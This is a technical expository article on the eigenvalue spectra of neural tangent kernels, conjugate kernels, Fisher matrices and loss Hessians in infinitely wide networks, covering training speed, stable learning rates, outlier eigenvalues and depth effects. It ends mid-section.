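# Eigenvalue spectra of neural tangent kernels and loss Hessians in infinitely wide neural networks

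## The three matrices and what their eigenvalues mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Training changes those parameters in small steps to bring the network's outputs on a set of example inputs closer to the targets. The standard method, gradient descent, computes the slope of the loss (a measure of the total error) with respect to every parameter and takes a step downhill. How fast the network learns, and which parts of the target it learns first, depends largely on the eigenvalues of a few matrices. An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction along which the matrix only scales vectors. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor, and the full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum.

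In a network of ordinary size, these matrices are random because the initial parameters are random, and they change during training. Very wide networks are simpler. Radford Neal showed in 1994 that an infinitely wide random network with one hidden layer is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that depends only on a mean and a covariance. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that a single fixed kernel governs gradient descent at infinite width. A kernel is a function that assigns a number to each pair of inputs, roughly a measure of how alike the network treats them. Evaluating it on all pairs from a training set gives a matrix whose eigenvalues can be computed before training.

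### The network and its two kernels

Take a fully connected network with $L$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each, inputs $x$ with $d$ coordinates and, for now, a single number as output. Each layer forms weighted sums of the values in the layer before and applies a nonlinear function $\phi$, the activation:

$$h^{1}(x)=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt d}\,W^{1}x+\sigma_b b^{1},\qquad h^{\ell+1}(x)=\frac{\sigma_w}{\sqrt m}\,W^{\ell+1}\phi(h^{\ell}(x))+\sigma_b b^{\ell+1},\qquad f(x)=h^{L+1}(x).$$

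The entries of every $W$ and $b$ start as independent standard Gaussians, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ set the scale of weights and biases. In this NTK parametrisation, the factor $1/\sqrt m$ stands outside the trainable weights, whereas practitioners usually build it into the weights' initial size. Moving it outside leaves the set of functions the network can represent unchanged but shrinks the gradient with respect to each weight, which keeps sums over all the gradients finite as $m$ grows. According to Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, the change is equivalent to using a width-dependent learning rate for each layer in the usual parametrisation.

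The conjugate kernel (CK) compares two inputs by the features they produce in the last hidden layer:

$$K_{ij}=\frac1m\,\phi(h^{L}(x_i))\cdot\phi(h^{L}(x_j)).$$

With $n$ training inputs it is an $n$-by-$n$ matrix. If one froze all layers but the last, the network would be a linear model on these features, and the CK would be the only matrix that mattered. Its infinite-width limit also goes by the name NNGP kernel, for "neural network Gaussian process", and *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020) uses a third name, random features kernel. (Strictly, the covariance of the Gaussian process is $\sigma_w^2K+\sigma_b^2$, but the literature is relaxed about this.)

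The neural tangent kernel (NTK) compares two inputs by their gradients with respect to all $p$ parameters $\theta$:

$$\Theta_{ij}=\nabla_\theta f(x_i)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_j).$$

The neural tangent kernel matrix $\Theta$ is also $n$-by-$n$. The entry $\Theta_{ij}$ measures how much the output at $x_i$ changes when a gradient step corrects the output at $x_j$. For a network with $c$ outputs, the matrix is $nc$-by-$nc$, but at infinite width it becomes block diagonal with $c$ identical blocks, so each eigenvalue of a block appears $c$ times.

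Both limits follow from a recursion over the layers. Write $\Sigma^{\ell}(x,x')$ for the covariance between the values $h^\ell_k(x)$ and $h^\ell_k(x')$ of one neuron at two inputs, and let $(u,v)$ be a Gaussian pair with the covariances that $\Sigma^\ell$ assigns to $x$ and $x'$. Then

$$\Sigma^{1}=\sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d}+\sigma_b^2,\qquad \Sigma^{\ell+1}=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]+\sigma_b^2,$$

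$$\Theta^{1}=\Sigma^{1},\qquad \Theta^{\ell+1}=\Sigma^{\ell+1}+\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]\;\Theta^{\ell}.$$

The limiting CK is the expectation $\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]$ at the last hidden layer, and the limiting NTK is $\Theta^{L+1}$. In the NTK recursion, the summand $\Sigma^{\ell+1}$ comes from the weights of the newest layer, and the product comes from the layers below.

These formulas are deterministic because of the law of large numbers. With one hidden layer's values fixed, the neurons of the next layer are independent Gaussians, and their covariance contains the average of $\phi(h_k(x))\phi(h_k(x'))$ over the fixed layer's $m$ neurons $k$. As $m$ grows, that average converges to its expectation, with fluctuations of order $1/\sqrt m$. For the NTK, the chain rule gives a double sum over pairs of neurons. Pairs of different neurons drop out because their gradients are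 orthogonal in the limit, leaving another average over $m$ terms. Jacot and colleagues applied this argument layer by layer, sending the first width to infinity, then the next, and so on.

For one hidden layer and the ReLU activation $\phi(z)=\max(0,z)$ the expectations have a closed form. Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, take $f(x)=\sqrt{2/m}\,\sum_j v_j\,\phi(w_j\cdot x)$ without biases. For inputs of length one the NTK depends only on $u=x\cdot x'$, the cosine of the angle between them:

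$$\kappa(u)=u\,\kappa_0(u)+\kappa_1(u),\qquad \kappa_0(u)=\frac{\pi-\arccos u}{\pi},\qquad \kappa_1(u)=\frac{u(\pi-\arccos u)+\sqrt{1-u^2}}{\pi}.$$

Here $\kappa_1$ comes from the gradients of the output weights $v_j$ and equals the CK in this scaling. The term $u\kappa_0$ comes from the first-layer weights, and $\kappa_0(u)$ is twice the probability that a random neuron is active on both inputs. The value of $\kappa(u)$ is 2 for an input paired with itself ($u=1$), $1/\pi\approx0.32$ for orthogonal inputs, and 0 for opposite inputs. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (2026) uses the formula for numerical experiments on diffusion models, which many image generators use.

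### The loss Hessian and its link to the NTK

The CK and NTK have one row per training input. The loss Hessian has one row per parameter. For the averaged squared loss $\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1{2n}\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2$, differentiating twice gives

$$H=\frac1n J^{\top}J+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)\,\nabla^2_\theta f(x_i),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the $n$-by-$p$ matrix with the gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ as its $i$-th row. The first term is the Gauss-Newton part. The remaining sum is the residual part, which weights the network's own second derivatives by the current errors and so disappears once the network fits the data exactly. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2019), in *The Asymptotic Spectrum of the Hessian of DNN Throughout Training*, proved that at infinite width the two parts act on asymptotically orthogonal directions. For losses other than the squared one, the Gauss-Newton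 part picks up an extra factor, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs.

The sizes are wildly different. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons that reads 784-pixel images has $p=2{,}788{,}001$ parameters, so its Hessian has nearly eight trillion entries. With 512 training images the NTK has 262,144. Yet the small matrix contains the whole nonzero spectrum of the Gauss-Newton part, because the NTK is $JJ^\top$ and the Gauss-Newton part is $J^\top J/n$. Suppose $JJ^\top v=\lambda v$ with $\lambda\neq0$. Multiplying by $J^\top$ gives

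$$J^\top J\,(J^\top v)=\lambda\,(J^\top v),$$

and $J^\top v$ is not zero, since its squared length is $\lambda\|v\|^2$. So each nonzero NTK eigenvalue $\lambda$ reappears in the Gauss-Newton part as $\lambda/n$, and the same argument with the roles of $J$ and $J^\top$ exchanged shows that nothing else does. The other eigenvalues, at least $p-n$ of them, are exactly zero. In the example above more than 99.98 per cent of the directions in parameter space are flat as far as this part goes.

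For squared loss, the Gauss-Newton part is also called the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the probabilities that a statistical model assigns to data are to changes in its parameters. If we treat the network's output as the mean of a Gaussian with variance one, the Fisher matrix averaged over the training inputs is $J^\top J/n$. *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants* (2019) makes the link to the NTK explicit, and several early results on NTK eigenvalues appeared as results on the Fisher matrix. *TorchNTK* (2022), which describes a software library for computing NTKs, uses this link to obtain the Fisher spectrum from the NTK.

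### How eigenvalues set the speed of training

Let the steps of gradient descent become so small that training is a continuous flow. The parameters obey $\dot\theta=-\frac1nJ^\top r$, where $r=f(X)-y$ is the vector of errors on the $n$ training inputs. By the chain rule the outputs change at the rate $J\dot\theta$, so

$$\dot r=-\frac1n\,JJ^\top r=-\frac1n\,\Theta\, r.$$

Now split the error along the eigenvectors $v_\alpha$ of the NTK, $r_\alpha=v_\alpha\cdot r$. The equations decouple into $\dot r_\alpha=-(\lambda_\alpha/n)\,r_\alpha$. If $\Theta$ does not change, the solution is

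$$r_\alpha(t)=r_\alpha(0)\,e^{-\lambda_\alpha t/n}.$$

The $n$ in the exponent depends on how the loss and kernel are normalized. Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, sum the loss over the data and get $e^{-\lambda t}$. Jacot and colleagues average the loss and divide the kernel by $n$, which also gives $e^{-\lambda t}$. Fan and Wang also point out that the equation for $\dot r_\alpha$ holds at every instant, even while the NTK is changing. The exponential solution, however, requires a constant kernel.

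Jacot and colleagues checked the exponential law on 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST collection. The three largest eigenvalues, divided by $n$, were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. An error along the top eigenvector therefore shrinks by a factor of $e$ in about 22 units of time, and an error along the next one in about 930. They then chose a target that differed from the initial network function only along the second eigenvector and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The errors of wider networks stayed closer to that direction and to the predicted curve. The narrow networks converged faster than predicted, probably because their NTK grew during training.

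Training in which the NTK stays almost constant is lazy training. The network then behaves like its first-order Taylor expansion around the initial parameters, a model that is linear in the parameters though still nonlinear in the input. One can write down its output at any input $x$ and any time without running gradient descent:

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta t/n}\big)\big(y-f_0(X)\big),$$

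where $\Theta(x,X)$ is the row of kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs. The 2018 proof that the NTK stays constant assumes an activation with a bounded second derivative, which ReLU lacks, although Jacot and colleagues thought the assumption dispensable. Lee and colleagues let all hidden widths grow together and proved that, for squared loss, the kernel and the outputs stay within order $1/\sqrt m$ of the linear model's for the whole of training, provided the smallest NTK eigenvalue is positive and the step size is small enough. The parameter vector moves only a bounded distance while its length grows in proportion to $m$. Each weight hardly changes, but millions of tiny changes add up to a finite change in the output. In ReLU networks trained on 128 digits for 131,072 steps, the measured change in the kernel fell off more like $1/m$.

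The same paper reports that the linear model closely matches a real convolutional network with 1,024 channels trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. It also reports that the gap between them widens as the training set grows, and that the agreement can break down late in training with the cross-entropy loss common in classification.

Actual training takes steps of finite size $\eta$, and the largest eigenvalue limits them. Near a minimum $\theta^*$ of a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$, look at the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a>0$. One step of gradient descent multiplies that distance by $1-\eta a$. The distance shrinks only if $|1-\eta a|<1$, which means $\eta<2/a$. Above that value the iterates jump back and forth across the minimum, farther each time. One bad direction is enough to ruin the run, so the condition for the whole loss is

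$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)}.$$

In the lazy regime with squared loss, this becomes $\eta<2n/\lambda_{\max}(\Theta)$. Lee and colleagues' theorem uses a slightly stricter bound, with $\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}$ in place of $\lambda_{\max}$. Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020) confirmed the $2/\lambda_{\max}$ scaling experimentally in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, but noted that no rigorous bound exists at finite width.

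With a fixed Hessian, $2/\lambda_{\max}$ is a limit on the step size, but outside the lazy regime the Hessian changes during training and this value is closer to an equilibrium. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reviews the quadratic argument above because real training only partly follows it. With gradients computed on the full training set, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to climb to $2/\eta$ and then hover there, and the run does not diverge. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) shows this for a three-layer network trained with step size 0.5, where the threshold is 4, and cites a 2023 proof that the third-order terms of the loss, which a quadratic lacks, push the eigenvalue back down. The explanation was still under discussion by September 2026, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) proposes a correction to the threshold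 that depends on the optimiser.

### Bulk, outliers and the condition number

A small example makes the remaining vocabulary concrete. Take three unit inputs, each pair at the same angle, so that their NTK has one value $a$ on the diagonal and one value $b$ everywhere else:

$$\Theta=\begin{pmatrix}a&b&b\\ b&a&b\\ b&b&a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The vector $(1,1,1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a+2b$. Any nonzero vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a-b$, and there are two linearly independent ones. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) shows that, for deep ReLU networks with biases, the suitably normalised NTK also approaches a matrix with equal off-diagonal entries as depth goes to infinity.

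The two equal eigenvalues correspond to the bulk of a large matrix's spectrum, where many eigenvalues lie close together and are described by a density. The eigenvalue $a+2b$ is an outlier, separated from the other two by a gap of $3b$. The condition number is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest, here $(a+2b)/(a-b)$. For the ReLU formula with orthogonal inputs, $a=2$ and $b=1/\pi$, so the eigenvalues are 2.64, 1.68 and 1.68, and the condition number is about 1.6. If the inputs are instead similar, with cosine 0.9, then $b=1.68$, the eigenvalues are 5.36, 0.32 and 0.32, and the condition number is 16.8.

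If the step size is half the threshold, the network learns the average of the three targets in a single step, because that step removes the average error, which lies along $(1,1,1)$. It learns the differences between the targets more slowly, because each step multiplies the differences between the three errors by one minus the inverse of the condition number. Shrinking these differences tenfold takes three steps for the orthogonal inputs and 38 for the similar ones.

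Xiao and colleagues also use the condition number to measure whether a network is trainable, but they divide by a typical bulk eigenvalue instead of the smallest. The two versions agree in the example but can differ enormously in a real data set, because two nearly identical inputs push one eigenvalue close to zero and leave the bulk where it was. Published condition numbers are comparable only if they use the same denominator.

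### Three limits that are easy to confuse

Most of the formulas so far are for the infinite-width limit, in which $m$ goes to infinity while the $n$ training inputs stay fixed. In this limit, both kernels become deterministic and training is lazy.

In the proportional limit, $n$, $d$ and $m$ go to infinity together at fixed ratios. Each entry of the CK still approaches its expectation, with an error of order $1/\sqrt m$. But the errors in all $n^2$ entries together shift the eigenvalues by order $\sqrt{n/m}$, which does not vanish because $n/m$ is fixed. Liao and Mahoney (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning*, state that for one hidden layer the CK converges to its expected matrix when the data are fixed, but not when $n$, $d$ and $m$ grow proportionally.

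Fan and Wang give the simple case of a network whose activation is the identity. At infinite width, its CK is the matrix of inner products between the inputs. If the inputs are orthonormal, every eigenvalue is 1, and so is the condition number. In the proportional limit, with one hidden layer four times as wide as the number of inputs, the eigenvalues follow the Marchenko-Pastur law, the standard distribution for the covariance matrix of random data. They spread from 0.25 to 2.25, so the condition number is 9 rather than 1, even though the network and the kind of data are the same.

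The feature-learning limit, which Jacot and colleagues (2019) call the mean-field limit, also sends the width to infinity, but it divides the network's output by $\sqrt m$ and multiplies the learning rate by $m$. At the start of training, the outputs change at the same rate as before. But because the output is smaller, the weights must move about $\sqrt m$ times as far to fit the same targets, and the gradients change over that distance. The NTK therefore changes by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows, so the exponential law with fixed rates no longer holds.

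Once the learning rate is taken into account, the rescaling leaves the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian unchanged and multiplies the residual part by $\sqrt m$. In the lazy limit, the residual part is a perturbation that shrinks as the errors shrink, and the large Hessian eigenvalues come from the NTK. At initialisation in the feature-learning limit, the residual part dominates the sum of the squared eigenvalues, and the NTK spectrum alone describes the curvature of the loss poorly.

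## Why the tangent kernel starts with one very large eigenvalue

At initialisation, the NTK of a standard ReLU network has one eigenvalue far above all the others, and the gap widens as the training set grows. The cause is that the kernel is positive even between inputs that have nothing in common. Suppose each input has kernel value $a$ with itself and the same value $b>0$ with every other input, as in the three-input example above. Then

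$$\Theta=(a-b)\,I+b\,\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of $n$ ones. The last term is a constant block, a matrix with $b$ in every entry. Its only nonzero eigenvalue is $nb$, with eigenvector $\mathbf 1$. Adding $(a-b)I$ raises every eigenvalue by $a-b$, so $\Theta$ has one eigenvalue equal to $a+(n-1)b$ and $n-1$ equal to $a-b$. More inputs push up the first and leave the rest where they were.

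In a real kernel matrix the off-diagonal entries differ, but a weaker statement survives. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least $v^\top\Theta v$ for any vector $v$ of length one. Choosing $v=\mathbf 1/\sqrt n$ gives

$$\lambda_{\max}\;\ge\;\frac1n\sum_{i,j}\Theta_{ij}\;=\;n\times(\text{average entry of }\Theta).$$

In *Order and Chaos*, Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2019) use the middle expression to measure the strength of the constant component. If the average entry stays above a fixed positive number, the top eigenvalue grows at least in proportion to $n$. The average eigenvalue stays constant because it equals the average diagonal entry, which does not depend on $n$.

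### One hundred orthogonal inputs

On 100 mutually orthogonal unit-length inputs, the one-hidden-layer ReLU kernel of Bietti and Mairal gives a matrix with diagonal entries $a=2$ and off-diagonal entries $b=1/\pi$. Its top eigenvalue is $2+99/\pi\approx33.5$, the other 99 are $2-1/\pi\approx1.68$, and its condition number is about 20.

The value $1/\pi$ comes from the mean of the activation. For orthogonal inputs, the two numbers $z=w\cdot x$ and $z'=w\cdot x'$ that reach a random neuron are independent standard Gaussians. The first-layer term $u\kappa_0(u)$ is zero at $u=0$, and the output-weight term factorises:

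$$2\,\mathbb E[\phi(z)\phi(z')]=2\,\mathbb E[\phi(z)]\,\mathbb E[\phi(z')]=2\left(\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}\right)^2=\frac1\pi.$$

ReLU never outputs a negative number, so its mean is positive, and any two inputs have at least this mean in common.

As in the three-input example, a step of half the largest stable size removes the average error at once and shrinks the remaining errors slowly. Here the largest stable step size is $2n/\lambda_{\max}\approx5.97$, and the remaining errors take 45 steps to shrink tenfold. With 1,000 orthogonal inputs, the top eigenvalue is 320. The largest stable step size is almost the same, 6.25, because the loss is an average over inputs, but the remaining errors take 437 steps to shrink tenfold.

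### Removing the mean

An activation is odd if $\phi(-z)=-\phi(z)$, as tanh is. Its mean over a centred Gaussian is zero, so without biases $\mathbb E[\phi(z)\phi(z')]=0$ for orthogonal inputs. The preactivations in the next layer are then also uncorrelated Gaussians, and the argument repeats at every layer. The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma^{\ell+1}$ in the NTK recursion are therefore zero. The 
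product $\mathbb E[\phi'(u)\phi'(v)]\,\Theta^\ell$ is also zero off the diagonal because $\Theta^\ell$ is zero there, although the expectation is positive. The NTK is therefore a multiple of the identity, and all 100 eigenvalues are equal.

The outlier returns if the network has biases, because they add $\sigma_b^2$ to the covariance of every pair. It also returns if the inputs are similar to each other on average. For example, raw pixel values are never negative, so two images almost always have a positive inner product, and their covariance stays positive after tanh is applied.

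One can also keep ReLU but subtract its mean, as Jacot and colleagues do in *Order and Chaos*, where they also rescale it. In the 100-input example, subtracting $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ from the activation lowers every entry of the NTK by exactly $1/\pi$. This removes only the constant block, leaving 100 eigenvalues of 1.68.

Theorists often remove the mean of the activations for convenience. *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?* (2025) notes that earlier random-matrix work on the CK used centred activations, whereas ReLU produces such outliers at every hidden layer even when the inputs have no preferred direction. *Hyperparameter Transfer for Dense Associative Memories* (2026) studies a family of networks that store patterns and gives the eigenvalue sizes for hidden features before division by the width. If $n$ grows in proportion to $m$, the outlier is of order $m^2$ and the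 bulk is of order $m$.

*Eigenvalue distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the quadratic scaling* (2025) discards the mean term before deriving the bulk. This is legitimate because changing an $n$-by-$n$ symmetric matrix by a matrix of rank $r$ shifts the fraction of eigenvalues below any level by at most $r/n$. For the same reason, a theorem about the density can be correct without describing the one eigenvalue that limits the step size.

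### The Fisher matrix of a deep network

Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks*, found the same constant block at any depth. They studied the Fisher matrix $J^\top J/n$ for independent Gaussian inputs and used the standard parametrisation, in which the weights themselves have variance $\sigma_w^2/m$.

The derivative of the output with respect to a weight is a product of two numbers: the activation of the neuron where the weight starts, and the derivative of the output with respect to the summed input of the neuron where it ends. The inner product of two gradients therefore splits into a forward and a backward factor for each layer,

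$$A_\ell(x,x')=\frac1m\,\phi(h^\ell(x))\cdot\phi(h^\ell(x')),\qquad B_\ell(x,x')=\sum_i\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial h^\ell_i}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial h^\ell_i},$$

with $A_0=x\cdot x'/d$. Let the input dimension and all $L$ hidden widths equal $m$. Define $\kappa_1=\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L+1}A_{\ell-1}B_\ell$ for an input paired with itself, and $\kappa_2$ as the same sum for two different inputs. To leading order, $JJ^\top$ then has $Lm\kappa_1$ on the diagonal and $Lm\kappa_2$ everywhere else, with one such block for each of the $c$ outputs. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix follow as before:

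$$\text{mean}=\frac{c\,\kappa_1}{m},\qquad \text{mean square}=cL\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\kappa_2^2+\frac{\kappa_1^2}{n}\right),\qquad \lambda_{\max}=L\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\kappa_2+\frac{\kappa_1}{n}\right)m.$$

As the width $m$ grows, the mean eigenvalue falls like $1/m$, the mean square stays constant and the maximum grows like $m$. These scalings are consistent because the matrix has about $Lm^2$ eigenvalues, so a single one of order $m$ is enough to keep the mean square at order 1. The small mean is less informative than it looks because it averages over all $p$ directions in parameter space, most of which have eigenvalue zero since $p$ exceeds $cn$.

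For two hidden ReLU layers with $\sigma_w^2=2$ and $\sigma_b^2=0.1$, the recursions give $\kappa_1\approx1.58$ and $\kappa_2\approx0.40$. With one output, $m=1{,}000$ and $n=100$, the formulas give a top eigenvalue of about 830, 99 other nonzero eigenvalues near 23, and a mean of 0.0016 over all two million eigenvalues. The top eigenvalue also grows with depth, through both the factor $L$ and $\kappa_2$.

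The forward and backward factors contain the same random weights, which makes their averages hard to compute. Karakida and colleagues followed earlier work on signal propagation in assuming that the backward factor can use an independent copy of the weights. According to *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*, Greg Yang proved that the limiting backward factors are the same without this assumption, for activations whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial. Jacot and colleagues, in their paper on the Hessian, also obtained the moments without it, but only for smooth activations.

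Karakida and colleagues compared the formulas with 100 randomly initialised networks for each of the tanh, ReLU and identity activations. The networks had two hidden layers and one output, and the data were 100 Gaussian inputs. All three statistics matched the theory at large width, and the mean matched even in narrow networks. The identity is an odd function, so the outlier in the identity networks came entirely from the biases.

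### Growth with width and growth with data

The factor $m$ in $\lambda_{\max}$ comes from the parametrisation. The NTK parametrisation shrinks the gradient of each weight by a factor of order $\sqrt m$, so the inner products of these gradients shrink by a factor of order $m$ and stop growing with width. The biases keep their full gradients. Their contribution is negligible in the standard parametrisation, because there are far fewer biases than weights, but it is comparable to that of the weights in the NTK parametrisation. *Pathological spectra* finds that the top eigenvalue in the NTK parametrisation does not depend on $m$ but still grows linearly with $n$.

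Even in the standard parametrisation, the ratio of the top eigenvalue to the other nonzero ones is $(\kappa_1+(n-1)\kappa_2)/(\kappa_1-\kappa_2)$, which does not depend on the width $m$. Widening the network therefore increases all the nonzero eigenvalues by the same factor. The ratio grows with the number of data points $n$.

The stretching still matters when training a standard network with a single learning rate, because the largest stable rate falls like $1/m$. Karakida and colleagues tested this on a grid of widths and learning rates. They used networks with three hidden layers and ten outputs, squared loss, and momentum of 0.9, so each step also adds 0.9 times the previous one. This momentum raises the largest stable rate from $2/\lambda_{\max}$ to $3.8/\lambda_{\max}$.

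The first data set consisted of 100 Gaussian inputs, with targets from another random network of the same kind. After 100 steps, the grid had split into a region where the loss exploded and one where it was falling. Every run above the predicted line exploded. Some runs below it did too, but the region containing them shrank as the networks became wider. The second test used one pass through 50,000 MNIST digits in batches of 500, and the line again marked the boundary well. The MNIST result is more surprising because the theorem concerns the curvature at a minimum whose weights look like random initial weights. The first experiment guarantees that such a minimum exists, since a random network produced the targets, but MNIST has no such guarantee. The line probably still works there because wide networks end training close to their initial weights.

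The $1/m$ rule depends on the squared loss. Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, proved that with cross-entropy, training remains stable for learning rates that fall only like $1/\sqrt m$. The outputs then grow without bound as the width increases, but the gradients stay bounded because they depend on the outputs only through the softmax, which turns outputs into probabilities. In their experiments on MNIST and on GPT language models, the best learning rate fell more slowly than $1/m$.

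Haas and colleagues also ruled out the catapult effect as an explanation. At finite width, a learning rate between $2/\lambda_{\max}$ and $4/\lambda_{\max}$ can make the loss rise at first and then move the network to a flatter region where training converges. In the two-layer linear model they analysed, however, this too requires learning rates of order $1/m$ in the standard parametrisation.

The best learning rate can depend on width even when the top eigenvalue does not. *Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (2025) finds that the best rate in the NTK parametrisation rises with width, because wider networks change their features less. The maximal update parametrisation (μP) scales initial weights and learning rates layer by layer so that features keep changing at any width. For linear networks, *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) shows that the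 best rate under μP tends to a nonzero constant as width grows. In the experiments of *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer* (2024), the top NTK eigenvalue under μP is initially independent of width but becomes dependent on it during training, while the top Hessian eigenvalue remains independent of width throughout.

### One outlier per output

With $c$ outputs, the outlier appears $c$ times, like every other eigenvalue of the NTK. Multiplying an eigenvector of the NTK by $J^\top$ gives the corresponding eigenvector of the Gauss-Newton part. For the all-ones vector of one output, this product is the sum of that output's gradients over all inputs, so each outlier's eigenvector in parameter space points along the average gradient of one output. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural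 Networks*, proved this for wide networks with biases or an activation of nonzero mean.

In *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, Kühn and Rosenow (2026) isolated the effect by gradually turning a linear network into a ReLU network. Their model had 20 inputs, 20 hidden neurons and three outputs, and they computed the Hessian where the loss is zero. The linear network has 60 nonzero eigenvalues. The ReLU network has three additional large eigenvalues, which come from its nonzero average gradient.

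With softmax outputs and cross-entropy, the Fisher matrix contains an extra factor that depends on the predicted probabilities. *Pathological spectra* shows that this factor spreads the outliers apart, and states that $c$ eigenvalues of order $m$ remain. Kühn and Rosenow count $c-1$, and saw nine in a trained ten-class network. The lower count is right when $n$ grows with $m$, because adding the same number to all $c$ outputs leaves the softmax unchanged, so the sum of the $c$ average gradients is a flat direction to leading order. The extra factor also changes during training. In a wide two-class network, the top eigenvalue fell towards zero with the factor included but stayed constant without it, so no single critical learning rate applies to the whole run.

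### Normalising the last layer

If the average gradient causes the outlier, subtracting the average output over the training set from each output should remove it. This replaces the kernel $\Theta$ with $P\Theta P$, where $P=I-\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top/n$. In the 100-input example, the eigenvalue of 33.5 becomes zero and the other 99 stay at 1.68.

For the Fisher matrix in the standard parametrisation, Karakida and colleagues proved that the benefit depends on the amount of data. If $n$ is fixed, all the nonzero eigenvalues, including the largest remaining one, still grow like $m$. If $n$ is proportional to $m$, the largest remaining eigenvalue grows no faster than $\sqrt m$, and in their simulations with $n=m$ it did not grow at all. Full batch normalisation, which also divides the outputs by their standard deviation, changes only the constants.

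Normalising the hidden layers before the activation does not remove the large eigenvalue. ReLU makes the centred values non-negative again, and the gradients with respect to the output weights alone then produce an eigenvalue of order $m$. Layer normalisation also fails, because it averages over the neurons of a layer for one input, while the outlier comes from an average over inputs.

*Order and Chaos* reaches more favourable conclusions because it places the normalisation after the activation. In that position, batch normalisation removes the constant component of the last hidden features, leaving only the output bias's contribution. At infinite width and for inputs of equal length, layer normalisation also placed after the activation is equivalent to centring and rescaling the activation.

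Karakida and colleagues repeated the grid of widths and learning rates with ReLU networks and 1,000 inputs. Without normalisation, the largest usable learning rate shrank as width grew, as predicted. Subtracting the mean from the output raised this limit and made it independent of width. They ran each grid point only once, which left visible stripes in the results. They also averaged over the whole training set, whereas practitioners normalise over small batches, so the experiment doesn't show how much of batch normalisation's practical benefit comes from removing the outlier eigenvalue.

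## How depth and initial weight scale change the condition number

The condition number $(a+(n-1)b)/(a-b)$ of an NTK with equal diagonal entries $a$ and equal off-diagonal entries $b$ depends on how similar the network's representations of two different inputs are. Each layer changes this similarity slightly, and the changes compound with depth. Whether the representations become more or less similar depends on the initial scales $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ of the weights and biases. Xiao and colleagues derived the effect on the NTK's eigenvalues by taking the width to infinity before increasing the depth.

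### The correlation map

Take a smooth, bounded activation such as tanh. As signals pass through the layers, the variance $\Sigma^\ell(x,x)$ soon settles at a value $q^*$ that depends only on $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$. If the inputs are scaled to start at $q^*$, the recursion for $\Sigma$ only has to track the correlation $c_\ell=\Sigma^\ell(x,x')/q^*$ between two inputs:

$$c_{\ell+1}=R(c_\ell)=\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi(u)\phi(v)]+\sigma_b^2}{q^*},$$

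where $u$ and $v$ are Gaussians with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c_\ell$. Identical inputs stay identical, so $c=1$ is a fixed point. The slope of the map there is

$$\chi_1=R'(1)=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\phi'(u)^2].$$

If two nearly identical inputs have correlation $1-\varepsilon$, their correlation one layer later is about $1-\chi_1\varepsilon$. The difference between them shrinks in the ordered phase, where $\chi_1<1$, and grows in the chaotic phase, where $\chi_1>1$. The critical line is the curve in the plane of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$ where $\chi_1=1$. Poole and colleagues described the two phases in 2016.

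The correlation map is increasing and convex between 0 and 1, so its slope at 1, $\chi_1$, determines the limiting correlation even for inputs that start far apart. If $\chi_1\le1$, the map's graph lies above the diagonal to the left of 1, and the correlation of every pair converges to 1. If $\chi_1>1$, the graph crosses the diagonal at some $c^*<1$, where its slope $\chi_{c^*}$ is below 1, and the correlation of every pair of different inputs converges to $c^*$.

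During backpropagation, each layer also multiplies the squared size of the gradients by $\chi_1$, so gradients vanish in deep ordered networks and explode in deep chaotic ones.

### The spectrum in each phase

With the variance fixed at $q^*$, the NTK recursion reduces to two numbers per layer, the diagonal entry $a_\ell$ and the off-diagonal entry $b_\ell$:

$$a_{\ell+1}=q^*+\chi_1a_\ell,\qquad b_{\ell+1}=q^*c_{\ell+1}+R'(c_\ell)\,b_\ell.$$

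The value of $b_\ell$ differs between pairs of inputs, but in a deep network these values all approach the same limit at the same rate, so the formula for the condition number applies to leading order.

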